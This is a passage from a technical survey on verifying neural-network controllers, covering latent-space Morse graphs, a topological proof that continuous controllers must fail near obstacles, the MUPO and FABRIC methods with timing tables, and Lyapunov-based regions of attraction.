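Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, give a condition that provides the link. Let E be the encoder, g the learned map on the compressed space and F the real system's step. Suppose N is an attracting block for g, and g(N) keeps a distance of at least τ from the outside of N. If

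the distance between g(E(x)) and E(F(x)) is always less than some fixed number below τ

for all real states x that E sends into N, then those states form an attracting block for the real system. The reason is simple. The learned map sends E(x) to a point at least τ inside N, and the code of the real next state is closer to that point than τ, so it is in N too.

This condition is a safety property, with x as the input and the prediction error as the output. If F is a known model, a verifier could in principle prove that the condition holds. For a physical robot, F is unknown, and the condition covers a high-dimensional set of states. Bailon and colleagues say that checking it in practice is impossible or computationally intractable.

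The paper's examples show that results obtained without this condition can be useful but unreliable. In a population model with three variables, the compressed system had a third attractor that a direct computation did not find. Sampled errors violated the condition, so the theorem could not be used to determine whether the attractor was real. In a 64-variable approximation of an equation with two stable patterns, a three-dimensional compressed system gave the wrong pattern for only 0.07% of starting points, but left 40% undecided. Using many more dimensions was not feasible because the computation needed for the graph grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

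### When every continuous controller fails

The cart that starts at exactly 0 never reaches either attractor. Every continuous controller with two attractors has such a start, because each region of attraction is an open set and a connected state space cannot be divided into two or more disjoint, nonempty open sets.

When an obstacle lies between the two outcomes, the starts in the middle become dangerous. Suppose a network steers a vehicle that drives at a steady speed towards an obstacle in the centre of the road. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations are continuous, so the vehicle's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started. If the vehicle passes on the left from one start and on the right from another, then as the start moves gradually from the first to the second, the position at which the vehicle draws level with the obstacle also moves gradually from left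 to right. The vehicle therefore hits the obstacle from some start in between.

A continuous controller can avoid this by always passing on the left, if that route is open from every start. If one start leaves room only on the left and another only on the right, every continuous controller fails from some start between them.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. Imagine a robot in a room with a pillar, which may start on any side of the pillar and has to reach the door within a fixed time:

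1. Choose a loop of starting positions around the pillar, and follow all of them at once.
2. The loop moves continuously, because both the controller and the physics are continuous. If the controller is safe, no point of the loop ever touches the pillar.
3. At the deadline, the whole loop is at the door, where there is room to shrink it to a point.
4. Together, these movements would shrink a loop around the pillar to a point without touching the pillar, which is impossible.

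The robot must therefore hit the pillar or miss the deadline from at least one starting position. More training cannot change this, and a verifier can reject the property without analysing the network. In three dimensions, a loop can slip over a compact obstacle, but the same argument works with a sphere of starting positions around the obstacle.

Sometimes the hole is in the state space itself. A pendulum's angles form a circle, so the loop of all angles at zero speed cannot be shrunk to a point. This is why no continuous controller can bring the pendulum upright from every starting state.

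The theorem does not apply to controllers that choose from a list, such as ACAS Xu, because their output can jump from one action to another. MUPO, an algorithm by Zou and colleagues, similarly trains a network to propose several actions with a probability for each, and the controller takes the most probable one. A tiny change in position can switch the choice from left to right.

In simulation, MUPO and a continuous controller trained with DSAC, an existing algorithm, earned similar rewards, and both seemed safe in tests from random starts. The researchers then started the vehicle on the centre line and 1 centimetre to either side of it. MUPO steered decisively to one side, while the DSAC controller changed its steering smoothly and broke the safety limits. Random tests can easily miss a narrow strip of unsafe starting positions. If the strip is 1 centimetre wide and starts are chosen uniformly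 at random across 4 metres, there is a 78% chance that 100 tests all miss it.

In a repeat of the comparison, a warehouse robot drove at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous controller, the robot avoided the obstacle when starting from either side but hit it when starting from the centre. With MUPO, the robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position tested.

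The paper presents these collisions as inevitable for continuous controllers, but its theorem does not prove this. The starting positions lay across the road rather than in a loop around the obstacle, so a continuous controller that always passes on one side might have been safe. The experiments show that training can produce a controller that passes on the left from some starting positions, passes on the right from others, and collides from some in between.

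Jumps also make verification harder. No Lipschitz constant exists across the line where MUPO changes its choice, so a Morse graph needs a different bound there. If the line crosses a cell, the verifier can bound each possible action separately and include the arrows for all of them.

### Comparison with closed-loop reachability

FABRIC, a verification method from Stanford, reduces the accumulated error by working from both ends of the time horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) splits the T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. The method encloses the states the system can reach in the first F steps, then works backwards from the unsafe set to enclose all states that could enter it within B steps. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last one also avoids the backward sets, the system is safe for all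 T steps. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the method checks that the last forward set lies inside a set of states that are certain to reach the goal.

The method is sound for systems with known equations and ReLU controllers, and it can account for bounded disturbances. The table gives times in seconds for the largest controllers. Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs one run for each.

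| System | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach goal | FABRIC, avoid unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with an actuator (TORA) | 20 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Car, 4 state variables | 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude, 6 state variables | 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For both properties together, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast on the car, but about half as fast on the aircraft and much slower on the easy cart problem.

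These guarantees differ from those of Morse graphs mainly in the time they cover:

| Method | Time covered | State variables in the experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABRIC | 10 to 50 steps | up to 6 | proof |
| Morse graph with a proven bound | unlimited | only a few are practical | proof |
| Morse graph with an estimated bound | unlimited | 2 to 4 | estimate |
| MORALS | unlimited | 4 to 96 | estimate |

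A region of attraction guarantees only where the system settles, and the path there may cross unsafe states. To rule out unsafe paths, a verifier can mark the unsafe cells and reject every starting cell with a path to one of them, but it also has to bound the motion between time steps.

Reachability analysis can sometimes cover unlimited time as well. If the set reached after k steps lies inside the starting set, the system never leaves the sets it reached during those k steps. The regions of attraction that Reachable Polyhedral Marching computes also cover unlimited time, but only for ReLU models.

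Lyapunov functions are another way to verify a controller over unlimited time. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) trains one for an existing controller and gives conditions under which all states where the function is below a certain value lie inside the region of attraction. After an actuator fault is identified, the method computes a new region for the controller without retraining it.
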